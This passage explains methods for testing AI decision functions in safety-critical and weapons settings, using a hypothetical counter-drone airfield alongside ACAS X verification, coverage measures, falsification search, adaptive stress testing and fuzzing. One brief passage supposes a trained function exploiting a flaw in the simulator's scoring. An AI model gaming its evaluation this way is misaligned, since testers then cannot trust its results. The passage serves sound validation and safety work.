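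The speed helps even without rounding. For the rule on valid replies, the reply is fixed, and precipitation and jamming are categories with five levels each and no values in between, which gives 25 combinations. The other nine factors need 25 points each, so the margin argument requires 25 × 25⁹ tests, again about 95 trillion. These would take 3,000 years in the simulator, but about 16 months on one core that runs the function alone, or half a day on a thousand cores. A complete check may therefore be feasible for a single rule and a small network, provided that L is as low as 5.

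These checks test one recommendation at a time and do not cover what happens after the operator acts on it and the situation changes. However, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the rounding idea to whole encounters.

### Checking every state of a finite model

Many of the drone's 9,765,625 sequences lead to the same place. For example, turning left and then right may leave it where turning right and then left would. Model checking therefore examines the situations that can arise, called states, instead of every sequence that leads to them.

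Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, explain the method with a children's board game in which players race a raven to pick fruit. The program starts from the opening position, works out every position that can follow, and repeats this for each position it has not met before, until no new ones appear. The full game has around 22,500 states. The program Storm then solves a set of equations over them. For a weapon facing an opponent, the equation for the probability p(s) of eventual failure from state s would be

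p(s) = max over the opponent's actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) p(s′)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and p is 1 in any state that counts as a failure. The maximum means that the answer holds for the most damaging opponent the model allows. If 10,000 states were enough to describe an engagement, the program could look 20 steps ahead with 20 × 10,000 × 5 = 1 million evaluations, whereas there are 95 trillion sequences of that length.

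The method also works when a neural network makes the system's choices. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small networks directly, without training. A tool then recorded the network's action in every state the network could reach, and the model checker Storm computed the probability that the network met a requirement. In one run, an edit raised the network's agreement with a list of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the edited network violated a safety requirement for its fuel reserve. A tester who looked only at the agreement figure would probably have called the edit an improvement.

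The model must be finite and fit in a computer's memory. In *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (2025), the largest model that ordinary checking could handle in one test had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states. With a 24th agent, the checker ran out of memory. Continuous quantities such as height have to be rounded, and the answer depends on how they are rounded.

von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, measured that effect on an early version of ACAS X. The computed probability of a near collision fell as they made the grid finer. This suggests that a coarse grid errs on the side of caution, though they point out that nothing guarantees it. At worst, the probability from any starting state was about 7 in 10,000. It dropped to about 2 in 100 million when they assumed that the pilot always obeyed at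 once, so most of the risk came from slow pilots. The search also turned up a rare case in which the pilot obeys and the aircraft still come too close, because the other aircraft first raises its climb rate and then lowers it at just the wrong moment. Random simulation could easily miss an event that unlikely.

### The ACAS X tables

The most ambitious complete check of this kind was of ACAS X itself, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to tell pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. Its designers computed a table of scores by optimisation instead of training a network, and the system looks up the scores for the current situation. The table covers seven quantities, including the distance between the aircraft, their climb rates and the previous instruction. It has 648,591,384,375 points, more than 2,600 times as many as the airfield's grid.

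In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out a formula for the positions and speeds from which a given instruction, if the pilot follows it, always keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically. They proved the formula correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They could then check each point of the table with some arithmetic instead of simulating every possible future from it, which would have been infeasible. They report that comparing the table with the formula took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each.

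Assuming a three-second delay before the pilot reacts, Jeannin and colleagues found that 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no available instruction that met the formula. The other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table gave an instruction that might lead to a near collision although a provably safe one existed. A second comparison, which assumed the pilot reacts at once, gave similar figures. In one of its counterexamples, two aircraft would have passed safely if the pilot had kept climbing, but the system told the pilot not to climb, which put them on a collision course. The cause was largely a poor estimate of timing in the table, which the designers set about improving.

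Most of the 15.2 billion counterexamples are probably less alarming than they sound, because ACAS X issues a new instruction every second and can often correct itself. When Jeannin and colleagues allowed for one later correction, between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples remained, depending on how they assumed the pilot would react. The ACAS X team had also found one of the faults independently by simulation, so ordinary testing could catch some of what the complete check caught.

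Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test, not a verification, because it does not cover the blended scores between the points. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, estimate that verifying the system directly would involve checking at least half a trillion cases. The proofs about safe positions do not depend on any one version of the table, so others can reuse them, as *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) does.

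The assumptions are a bigger worry for a weapons tester than the gaps. The check assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues relaxed the second assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own choices, and proved that the pilot still has a safe response. They had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more agile aircraft. An airliner's type suggests a reasonable limit, but the airfield's testers would have to guess one for drones that the enemy has not yet flown.

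## Choosing test cases and measuring coverage

When testers can't run every case, they have to choose some and report how much of the problem those cases covered. The Department of Defense uses "coverage" in its guidebook to mean the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. To measure coverage, testers need a list of things to count. Some testers count conditions outside the system, such as weather and range, while some researchers count what happens inside the network.

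### Pairs and triples of conditions

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors at a time, rather than all 244 million full combinations for the airfield. The 12 factors form 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of levels, such as heavy rain with a late identification reply. That makes 1,650 two-level combinations, and there are 27,500 three-level combinations. Covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, because each test includes only one of a pair's 25 combinations. Covering every set of three factors takes at least 125 tests for the same reason.

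Twelve factors with five levels each need more than 25 tests to cover every pair of levels. If 25 tests were enough, each pair would appear exactly once, so no two tests could agree on more than one factor. For each factor, any given test shares its level with four of the other 24 tests. These groups of four can't overlap, so there can be at most 24 / 4 = 6 factors. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 25 as the exact minimum for up to six five-level factors and 29 for seven, so 12 factors need at least 29.

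The testers can build a set of 45 tests by hand. They start with the 25 tests for six factors and match each of the other six factors to a different one of the first six, giving it the same levels. These tests cover every combination of two factors' levels except unequal levels within a matched pair. Twenty more tests cover those. In each, the first six factors all take one level and the other six all take a different one, and there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to choose the two levels.

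For larger combinations, mathematicians have published constructions that testers can use directly.

| Combinations covered | Number of combinations | Tests needed, at least | Tests in a known set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two levels | 1,650 | 29 | 45 |
| Every three levels | 27,500 | 145 | 225 |
| Every four levels | 309,375 | 725 | 1,245 |

If each test takes an hour of flying, 225 live tests are expensive but possible, whereas testing every combination would take 28,000 years. The number of tests needed also grows slowly as factors are added. A known set of 245 tests covers every combination of levels for any three of up to 24 factors, whereas testing every combination of just 20 factors would take 95 trillion tests.

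The smallest test set can be hard to find. Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, reports that the standard tables of best known sizes disappeared from their university's website in 2025. Archived copies remain, but they list the sizes and give only hints about how to construct the tests. A test set may also contain impossible cases, such as heavy fog with 20 km visibility if fog were a factor. A tester who deletes such a case also loses the other 65 pairs in it.

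Where simulations run quickly, random cases do nearly as well as designed ones. If the 3,000 random engagements from the first section drew every level equally often, they would almost certainly include every combination of three levels, about 99% of four-level combinations, and 17% of six-level combinations. Small designed sets are mainly useful for live trials and slow, detailed simulators.

The Department of Defense's guidebook instead advises running large batches of cheap simulations first, then concentrating expensive tests on informative conditions, because a test that the AI is certain to pass or certain to fail adds little. At the airfield, that would mean more flights near the point where the function switches from "hold fire" to "refer". This makes sense if the simulator is roughly right. If it is wrong about heavy rain, the testers may skip the flights that would have revealed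 the error, so they should probably keep some of the evenly spread tests.

### The evidence for small combinations

The argument for covering only a few factors at a time comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) used fault reports to work out how many factors had to take particular values to trigger each failure. In a web browser, one factor was enough for 29% of the faults, one or two for 76%, and up to three for 95%. The figures for medical device software were 66%, 97% and 99%. No fault in their collections needed more than six factors.

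The reports include only faults that someone noticed. A fault that occurs only when nine factors combine may never have affected a user, so the reports probably understate how common such faults are.

A more serious problem is that ordinary programs and learned functions fail for different reasons. A programmer writes branches such as "if the reply is late and the range is under 1 km", and each branch usually involves only a few factors. A network adds up contributions from all its inputs at once. Suppose the airfield's function wrongly recommends engagement whenever any eight or more of the 12 factors are at their worst level. No combination of three levels is enough to trigger this fault, so the 225 tests are not guaranteed to find it. About 1 in 1,700 cases drawn uniformly at random would trigger it. If the 225 tests behaved like random draws for this fault, they would have about a one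 in eight chance of catching it, while 3,000 random cases would have about an 83% chance.

Covering small combinations of conditions is still a sensible minimum for a learned function. A function that fails on slow drones among birds, for example, has a fault that depends on only two conditions, and the method finds it with few tests. But the 95% figure describes hand-written programs and can't be assumed to hold for learned functions.

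### Comparing training data with the place of use

The same counting also works on data that nobody designed as a test. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, use it to compare the data that trained a model with the data the model will meet in use. If F is the set of level combinations seen in the field and T is the set seen in training, their measure is

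|F \ T| / |F|

where F \ T means the combinations that are in F but not in T. They illustrate it on the problem of predicting how well a model will perform on a new dataset without retraining.

Suppose the airfield's training data contain 1,500 of the 1,650 pairs, or about 91%. The defence then moves to a northern base, where a month of sensor logs contains 900 pairs. If 60 of those never occurred in training, the measure is 60 / 900, or about 7%. The list of the 60 pairs is more useful than the percentage because it shows which conditions were missing from training. If most of the pairs involve snow, the testers know to simulate snow next, and the commander knows to be careful when it snows.

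A combination that occurred once in training counts the same as one that occurred 10,000 times, so a result of zero doesn't show that the function learned to handle everything at the new base. The logs also record only what has already happened there, and an enemy may arrive in conditions that didn't occur during a quiet month.

### Counting neurons

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that code coverage does not necessarily indicate whether a whole autonomous system was tested adequately. It indicates almost nothing about how well a neural network was tested, because the same few lines of code multiply and add the weights for every input, and a single test can execute all of them.

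Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as a replacement in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is another name for one of the network's units. For a test set X and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (number of units whose output exceeds t for at least one input in X) / (total number of units)

Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of several networks. Code coverage was 100%, but neuron coverage, their new measure of the share of units activated, never went above 34%, so it at least left room for improvement. They then searched for inputs that activated new units and made similar networks disagree, and found thousands of errors.

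A toy network shows how the measure works. It has two inputs between 0 and 1, closeness a and speed b, and four units:

h₁ = max(0, a − 0.5), h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − a), h₃ = max(0, b − 0.5), h₄ = max(0, 0.5 − b)

It recommends engagement when e = 2h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 2h₄ − 1 is above zero. Suppose every object in this example has sent a valid identification reply, so "engage" is always wrong.

| Case | a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | e |
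|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: close and fast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| B: distant and slow | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| C: close and slow | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | **+0.6** |

With a threshold of zero, case A activates two of the four units, so coverage is 50%. Adding case B raises it to 100%. The function passes both tests but still recommends firing on the friendly aircraft in case C. None of these units can exceed 0.5, so a tester who set the threshold at 0.5 would report 0% coverage no matter how many tests he ran.

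### More demanding criteria

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) sets out several finer measures. The best known divides each unit's range of outputs in training into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Others count outputs beyond the training range, or the units that were ever among the most active in their layer. If each toy unit ranged from 0 to 0.5 in training and k is 5, cases A and B reach 8 of the 20 sections, or 40%. Case C reaches no new section, so a tester guided by this measure would have no reason to run it. Counting each unit's sections separately doesn't help find a fault caused by two units being active together.

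*Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) looks at how units affect one another. It adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical software. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The hand-written rule in the first section, about range, speed and friendly aircraft, needs four tests: one that meets all three conditions and three that each break a different one.

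In a network, the decision is a unit in one layer and the conditions are the units in the layer before. One version of the criterion requires two inputs for each pair of condition and decision units. Between the two inputs, the condition unit must switch on or off, every other unit in its layer must stay on or off as it was, and the decision unit must change sign. To meet this for h₄ and e in the toy network, a tester can use a = 0.9 with b = 0.1 and then b = 0.5, which changes e from +0.6 to −0.2. The first input is case C, so here the criterion leads the tester to the failure.

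Some of the required pairs of inputs don't exist. Covering h₂ and e would require e to be positive while h₁ is off, which can't happen in this network. At most two of the four pairs of units can therefore be covered. In a larger network, testers often can't tell whether a missing pair of inputs is impossible or just hard to find. The airfield's network, with two layers of 64 units and three outputs, has 4,288 pairs of condition and decision units. Two random inputs would rarely switch one unit while leaving the other 63 in its layer unchanged, so Sun and colleagues generated tests by optimisation.

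Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*, instead measure how unlike the training data a new input is. They compare the outputs of the network's units, not the raw inputs. One of their two scores for a new input x is

surprise = d₁ / d₂

Here d₁ is the distance from x to the nearest training example with the label the network gives x, and d₂ is the distance from that example to the nearest one with a different label. A high score means x is far from training examples with its label, relative to the distance between those examples and ones with other labels. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into sections and counts how many contain the score of at least one test.

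Kim and colleagues found that retraining on inputs chosen by surprise improved accuracy on deliberately altered images by up to 77.5%. But choosing inputs this way can miss unintended engagements, because a friendly drone with a broken transponder may look just like the hostile drones in training. If d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.8, the drone's surprise (d₁/d₂) is only 0.25, and the function recommends firing on it with high confidence.

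### Whether network coverage predicts faults

Early support for these measures came partly from tests in which coverage and errors rose together. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues suspected that this was because researchers had made the test inputs with an attack program, which alters images until the network gets them wrong. The alterations may also push units into unusual states. A test set with more attacked images would then have both more errors and higher coverage, even if coverage doesn't help to find errors. When Li and colleagues used unaltered natural inputs instead, they found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network got wrong.

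Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term to existing attack programs that rewarded activating a wider variety of units, to see whether this produced better tests. Higher coverage went with tests that found fewer defects, used less natural images, and produced errors concentrated on fewer labels.

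Two other groups studied whether coverage relates to network quality. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 100 networks on 25 measures and stated their result in the title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, also compared test generators. Programs that followed the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, found defects more effectively than programs guided by coverage. Retraining on what the gradient programs found also made networks more robust.

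There are two reasonable replies to this criticism. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated Yan's work with a larger network and higher-resolution images. They confirmed that coverage was the weaker guide, but also that retraining against the gradient attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided programs had found. The two methods seem to find different faults, which is a reason to use both. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accept much of the criticism but blame the practice of counting units one at a time. They instead measure how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, and report that this tracks the diversity of a test set better. The toy network supports considering units together, since only the combination of h₁ and h₄ distinguishes case C.

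Most of these experiments used image classifiers, so their results may not hold for a small network with 12 inputs that chooses among three recommendations. Still, reaching 95% neuron coverage in tests is not a good reason to accept a weapon. Coverage measures are more useful for suggesting tests than for deciding when to stop testing.

### Policies and agents

A policy makes a series of decisions, so testers also need to cover sequences. The hostile drone in the previous section could make one of five manoeuvres at each of 10 steps, which gives 9,765,625 sequences. There are only 125 possible runs of three consecutive manoeuvres, and each flight contains eight of them, so sixteen well-chosen flights can include them all. These flights would catch a function that fails on "climb, dive, climb", but not one that fails only when the drone turns left at step 2 and dives at step 9.

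Other measures count the situations that the policy gets into. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2022) built *MDPFuzz*, a testing program that estimates how likely each new series of situations is, given those already seen, and favours the unlikely ones. They reported that the program found more failures with this guidance. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the program for *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz* and tried it on the original four tasks and three new ones. In most cases it found more faults without the coverage guidance. Coverage of situations therefore has the same difficulty as coverage of neurons, because a new situation is not necessarily dangerous.

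For AI agents that follow written instructions, testers can measure coverage by counting how many of the instructions the tests exercise. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, studied "skills", reusable documents that tell an agent how to do a kind of task. They rewrote each document as rules of the form "when X, the agent shall do Y". A run covers a rule if X happens, and the agent passes if it then does Y. They extracted 4,283 rules from 202 skills and ran five combinations of agent and model on 87 tasks, three times each.

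On average, the runs covered between 38.66% and 45.51% of the rules. The combination with the lowest success rate, 33%, covered 44% of the rules, while one that succeeded on 53% of the tasks covered 39%. In all five combinations, successful runs covered more of the rules than failed ones, by between 5 and 17 percentage points. The agents followed 73% of the rules that applied when a task succeeded and 70% when it failed. A tester who checked only whether the task succeeded would have missed most of the rule violations.

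The figures depend on a language model that judged which rules each run covered. In a sample of 359 cases, two people agreed with each other 98% of the time, and the model agreed with the human labels 89% of the time. That level of agreement is good enough to show that large parts of the skills went untested, but not to rank two agents a few points apart. When Tan and colleagues put more emphasis on the instructions that agents had ignored, an average of 16% of previously failed tasks succeeded. They had identified the failures from a single earlier run, so some of those tasks might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

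*Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (2026) counts coverage before the agent runs. An agent proposes which operations a test should exercise according to the written skill, and human reviewers correct the list. This is useful for planning, but the system may behave differently when it runs. If the airfield's testers write a scenario that should end in a referral and the function holds fire instead, they would still count the referral as covered, although it never happened.

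The airfield's duty to defend applies only when a hostile drone comes within 2 km, so a run in which none does automatically satisfies the requirement and even gets a positive robustness score. A thousand such runs would all pass without showing whether the system defends the airfield when it should. Testers should therefore report how many runs triggered each requirement as well as how many violated it.

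All these measures need a list of possibilities that stays fixed during testing. Richard and colleagues point out that established methods require limits clear enough for a sample to represent the whole, though not a list of every behaviour. An agent that chooses its own sources and tools, and keeps memories between sessions, can add possibilities after testers have finished counting them. The frozen counter-drone function can't add any, so its coverage figures are easier to interpret.

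### What a coverage figure supports

Suppose every test in a set of 225 has a valid reply, and the set includes every combination of listed levels for any three other factors. If the function meets the rule on valid replies in all 225 tests, the testers can conclude that no combination of up to three of those levels always makes it break the rule. They can't rule out a fault that also depends on a fourth factor, or one that appears at 41 metres per second when they tested only 30 and 50.

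The testers can't calculate a failure rate from the result, because they chose the 225 cases to differ from one another, not to match how often each condition occurs at the airfield.

A neuron coverage of 95% means only that 95% of the network's units were active at least once during testing. If the other 5% were often active in training, the tests have probably left out some situation that the training included, and the testers can search the training data to find it.

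Testers should publish the list of whatever they count along with the coverage percentage, because even 100% coverage of the airfield's 12 factors leaves out any decoy that those factors don't describe.

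## Searching for failures in simulation

Coverage measures help testers spread out their test cases, but testers looking for a failure can do better by using each result to choose the next case. Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the system breaks its specification. The search only requires running a simulator and observing the outcome, so testers can use it on networks far too large to analyse weight by weight. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from the related tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures happen.

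### One search at the airfield

The search controls what Corso and colleagues call disturbances, such as wind, sensor errors and the movements of other aircraft. The simulator turns a sequence of disturbances x into a run, and a cost function c(x) measures how close that run came to breaking the rule. The search looks for the x that minimizes c(x). If the cost is the rule's robustness score, any x for which c(x) is below zero produces a failure.

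Suppose the airfield's testers want to find a case where the system breaks the rule against recommending engagement beyond 3 km. They start from the logged run that scored 0.1, in which a drone flew straight at the airfield at 50 metres per second. The program then changes one thing about the run at a time.

| Run | Speed | Rain | Birds | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 m/s | none | 0 | 0.10 | start here |
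| 2 | 60 m/s | none | 0 | 0.06 | keep the change |
| 3 | 60 m/s | none | 20 | 0.14 | go back to run 2 |
| 4 | 60 m/s | steady | 0 | 0.02 | keep the change |
| 5 | 65 m/s | steady | 0 | −0.03 | report a failure |

In run 5, the function recommended engaging the drone while the drone was at least 30 metres beyond the limit. The engineers can replay the run and may find that rain made the radar report the drone as closer than it was. A pass/fail result would have been the same for each of the first four runs, so the program could not have used it to choose rain over birds.

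This program never accepts a higher score, so it can get stuck. Adding birds raised the score at 60 metres per second, but birds together with a much slower drone might have caused a worse failure. Simulated annealing addresses this by sometimes accepting a scenario with a higher score, with probability exp(−β × increase in score). With β = 20, the program would have kept the birds about 20% of the time.

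### Choosing the next scenario

Random sampling picks each test without using earlier results, so it needs no score to guide it and the runs can go in parallel. If the testers draw from a realistic mix of scenarios, the share of runs that fail also estimates the failure rate. The Department of Defense describes a version called automatic domain randomisation, which varies both the surroundings (lighting, weather, terrain) and the system's own limits, such as sensor noise. The department warns that setting realistic ranges takes expert knowledge. The main drawback of random sampling is the number of runs needed, because a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs takes an average of 100,000 runs to find.

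Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios, combines the ones with the lowest scores and randomly changes the combinations. Corso and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to converge, but can work well when there are very many inputs.

If each run takes an hour, Bayesian optimisation is probably a better choice. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses the model to predict the score of an untried scenario and estimate how uncertain that prediction is. The program then runs a scenario whose predicted score is either bad or highly uncertain. The usual models work poorly with many inputs or many thousands of runs.

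Tree search suits long engagements because it reuses the opening moves of earlier runs. If "climb, then dive" brings the drone close to causing a failure, the program tries different third moves from that point instead of starting again. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, and the tree can become unmanageably large if a run has many steps. Reinforcement learning avoids storing a tree by training a policy that picks each disturbance based on the current situation, but it may need many runs and a lot of tuning.

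Testers can also use a simulator to choose which tests to run on the real system, where testing is more expensive. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that corrects the simulator's predictions with the few real results available, because simulated failures often do not occur on the real system. It then favours tests that seem likely to cause failures and that differ from one another. On driving, manipulation and walking tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

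### Adaptive stress testing

A search that can choose any disturbance will usually find a failure, but often one that is little help to engineers. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driving software could avoid. Their method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure instead.

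It treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem. At each step the searching agent picks a disturbance x in situation s, and its rewards are:

- log p(x | s) for each step, where p is the probability of that disturbance in that situation
- a bonus R if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, for example how far apart two aircraft were at their closest

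Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely sequence has the highest total. Suppose the airfield's function recommends firing on a friendly aircraft after three radar errors that each have a probability of 1 in 10, or after two that each have a probability of 1 in 100. The first sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in 10,000, so the search gives the first a higher total. The bonus is the same for every failure, so testers who care more about an airliner than a small friendly drone would have to set a larger bonus for failures involving the airliner.

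Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system whose tables Jeannin and colleagues checked in full. The Federal Aviation Administration gave them the software as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set. They got round this by having the search choose seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the program could return to any earlier moment by replaying them. At each point in its tree it either tried a new seed or took the known one with the highest value of

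Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to that point, n is the number of times the program has tried the seed, and c is a constant. The second term is large for seeds that the program has rarely tried, which stops it from settling too early on one line of attack.

The search varied only the pilots' flying, excluding the climbs and descents they made in response to instructions. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar records, with starting positions likely to lead to trouble. The search found a near collision in 18 of these encounters, using 2,000 simulated runs for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 runs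 for each. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were dangerous and the search picked the worst flying it could find. The useful result was a list of causes. In several encounters, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so a pilot told to climb began the climb below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three pilots got the same vertical rate to follow, which did nothing to separate them. The ACAS X team already knew about this and was working on it. Some other failures mattered less because they required a pilot to fly hard against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots do not normally do.

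Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators, one with ACAS X and one with the older system, TCAS, and rewarded the search for finding encounters in which only ACAS X failed. They kept the ten runs with the highest reward from each of 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of the 27,000 runs ended in a near collision. When they instead rewarded encounters in which only TCAS failed, 39 did. So ACAS X, though safer overall, had some weaknesses that its predecessor lacked. The airfield's testers could compare versions this way each time the developers retrain the function, to find cases that the old version handled and the new one does not.

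Adaptive stress testing has since spread to flight management, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships. The method needs one important change for weapons, because probabilities make sense for rain and radar errors but not for the enemy's choices. If only 1 in 10,000 past drones flew a certain zigzag, the method penalises that zigzag heavily, but an enemy who learns that it works will fly it every time. Testers should probably penalise the search for unlikely weather but not for any enemy manoeuvre inside the operating envelope. Even then, the result is one sequence of moves, whereas a real opponent may learn a strategy that reacts to the defence.

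### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

A score can guide a search only if it gets worse as the agent approaches failure. Sometimes the only signal is whether the agent failed, and a good agent rarely does. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was worse, to train a second network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. To test the finished agent, their program draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails.

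They tried it on a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, with five trained agents for each task.

| Median over five agents | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in runs | 198 times | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, using the predictor cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding a failure, which is more runs than it took to train the agent. A careful team could easily have tested such an agent with random runs for a day and concluded that it never fell.

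Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 never failed in random testing, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. With the predictor, they could pick a version more than three times as reliable.

A simpler approach is to rerun every starting condition that caused a failure in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent because the agent had learned to handle those cases, though it still failed on others.

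The predictor relies on the finished agent failing in ways related to how earlier versions failed, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is not enough when this assumption is false. The assumption is more plausible for failures caused by a lack of skill than for faults that only a capable agent can have. If the counter-drone function learned late in training to exploit a flaw in the simulator's scoring, the earlier versions would provide no examples of that fault.

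### Fuzzing trained policies

A fuzzer starts from a stock of test cases, changes them at random and usually keeps the versions that look promising. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) gave five fuzzers and random testing 12 hours each on several trained agents, including a two-legged walking robot and a car in city traffic. The researchers counted a crash only if a different, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start. At the airfield, this check would exclude a case where a drone first appears 300 metres from the runway, because no function could stop it in time.

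| Method | Walking robot: runs | Walking robot: crashes | City driving: crashes | City driving: groups of similar crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

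These are averages over five repeats, and the city-driving counts varied widely between repeats. On the walking robot, random testing beat four of the five fuzzers, largely because it spent no time deciding what to run. It did less well in city driving, where each run is slow and there are 66 inputs. An updated version of MDPFuzz found the most crashes on both tasks, but its city crashes fell into only two groups of similar behaviour. G-Model's 188 crashes in ten groups may be more useful to an engineer looking for things to repair.

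Different methods found crashes from starting conditions that hardly overlapped. Kang and colleagues take this as a reason to combine fuzzers. It also suggests that each method missed many of the conditions that lead to crashes, since methods that found nearly all of them would have found mostly the same ones.

Repaired agents need new tests from a different search method than the one that found their failures. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which introduced the fuzzer CureFuzz, reports that CureFuzz found 73% fewer faults after its developers retrained agents on the failures it had found. When Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot on CureFuzz's crashes, CureFuzz found 804 crashes both before and after, while random testing found 4,399 before and 6,502 after. Retraining on crashes from random testing raised the robot's failure rate on 1,000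 separate cases from 1.6% to 2.6%. SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes but gave the most dependable repairs, as all six methods found fewer crashes after retraining.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

A commander will want to know how often the function fails. If the true failure probability is p, an estimate from N random runs has a relative error of about 1/√(Np). For a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs, reducing that error to 10% takes about 10 million runs, of which about 100 fail. The airfield's fast simulator could complete them in under three hours, but a detailed one that takes a minute per run would need 19 years.

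Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulations and then corrects for having done so. The testers draw scenarios from a different mix q instead of the natural mix p, and compute

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that failed

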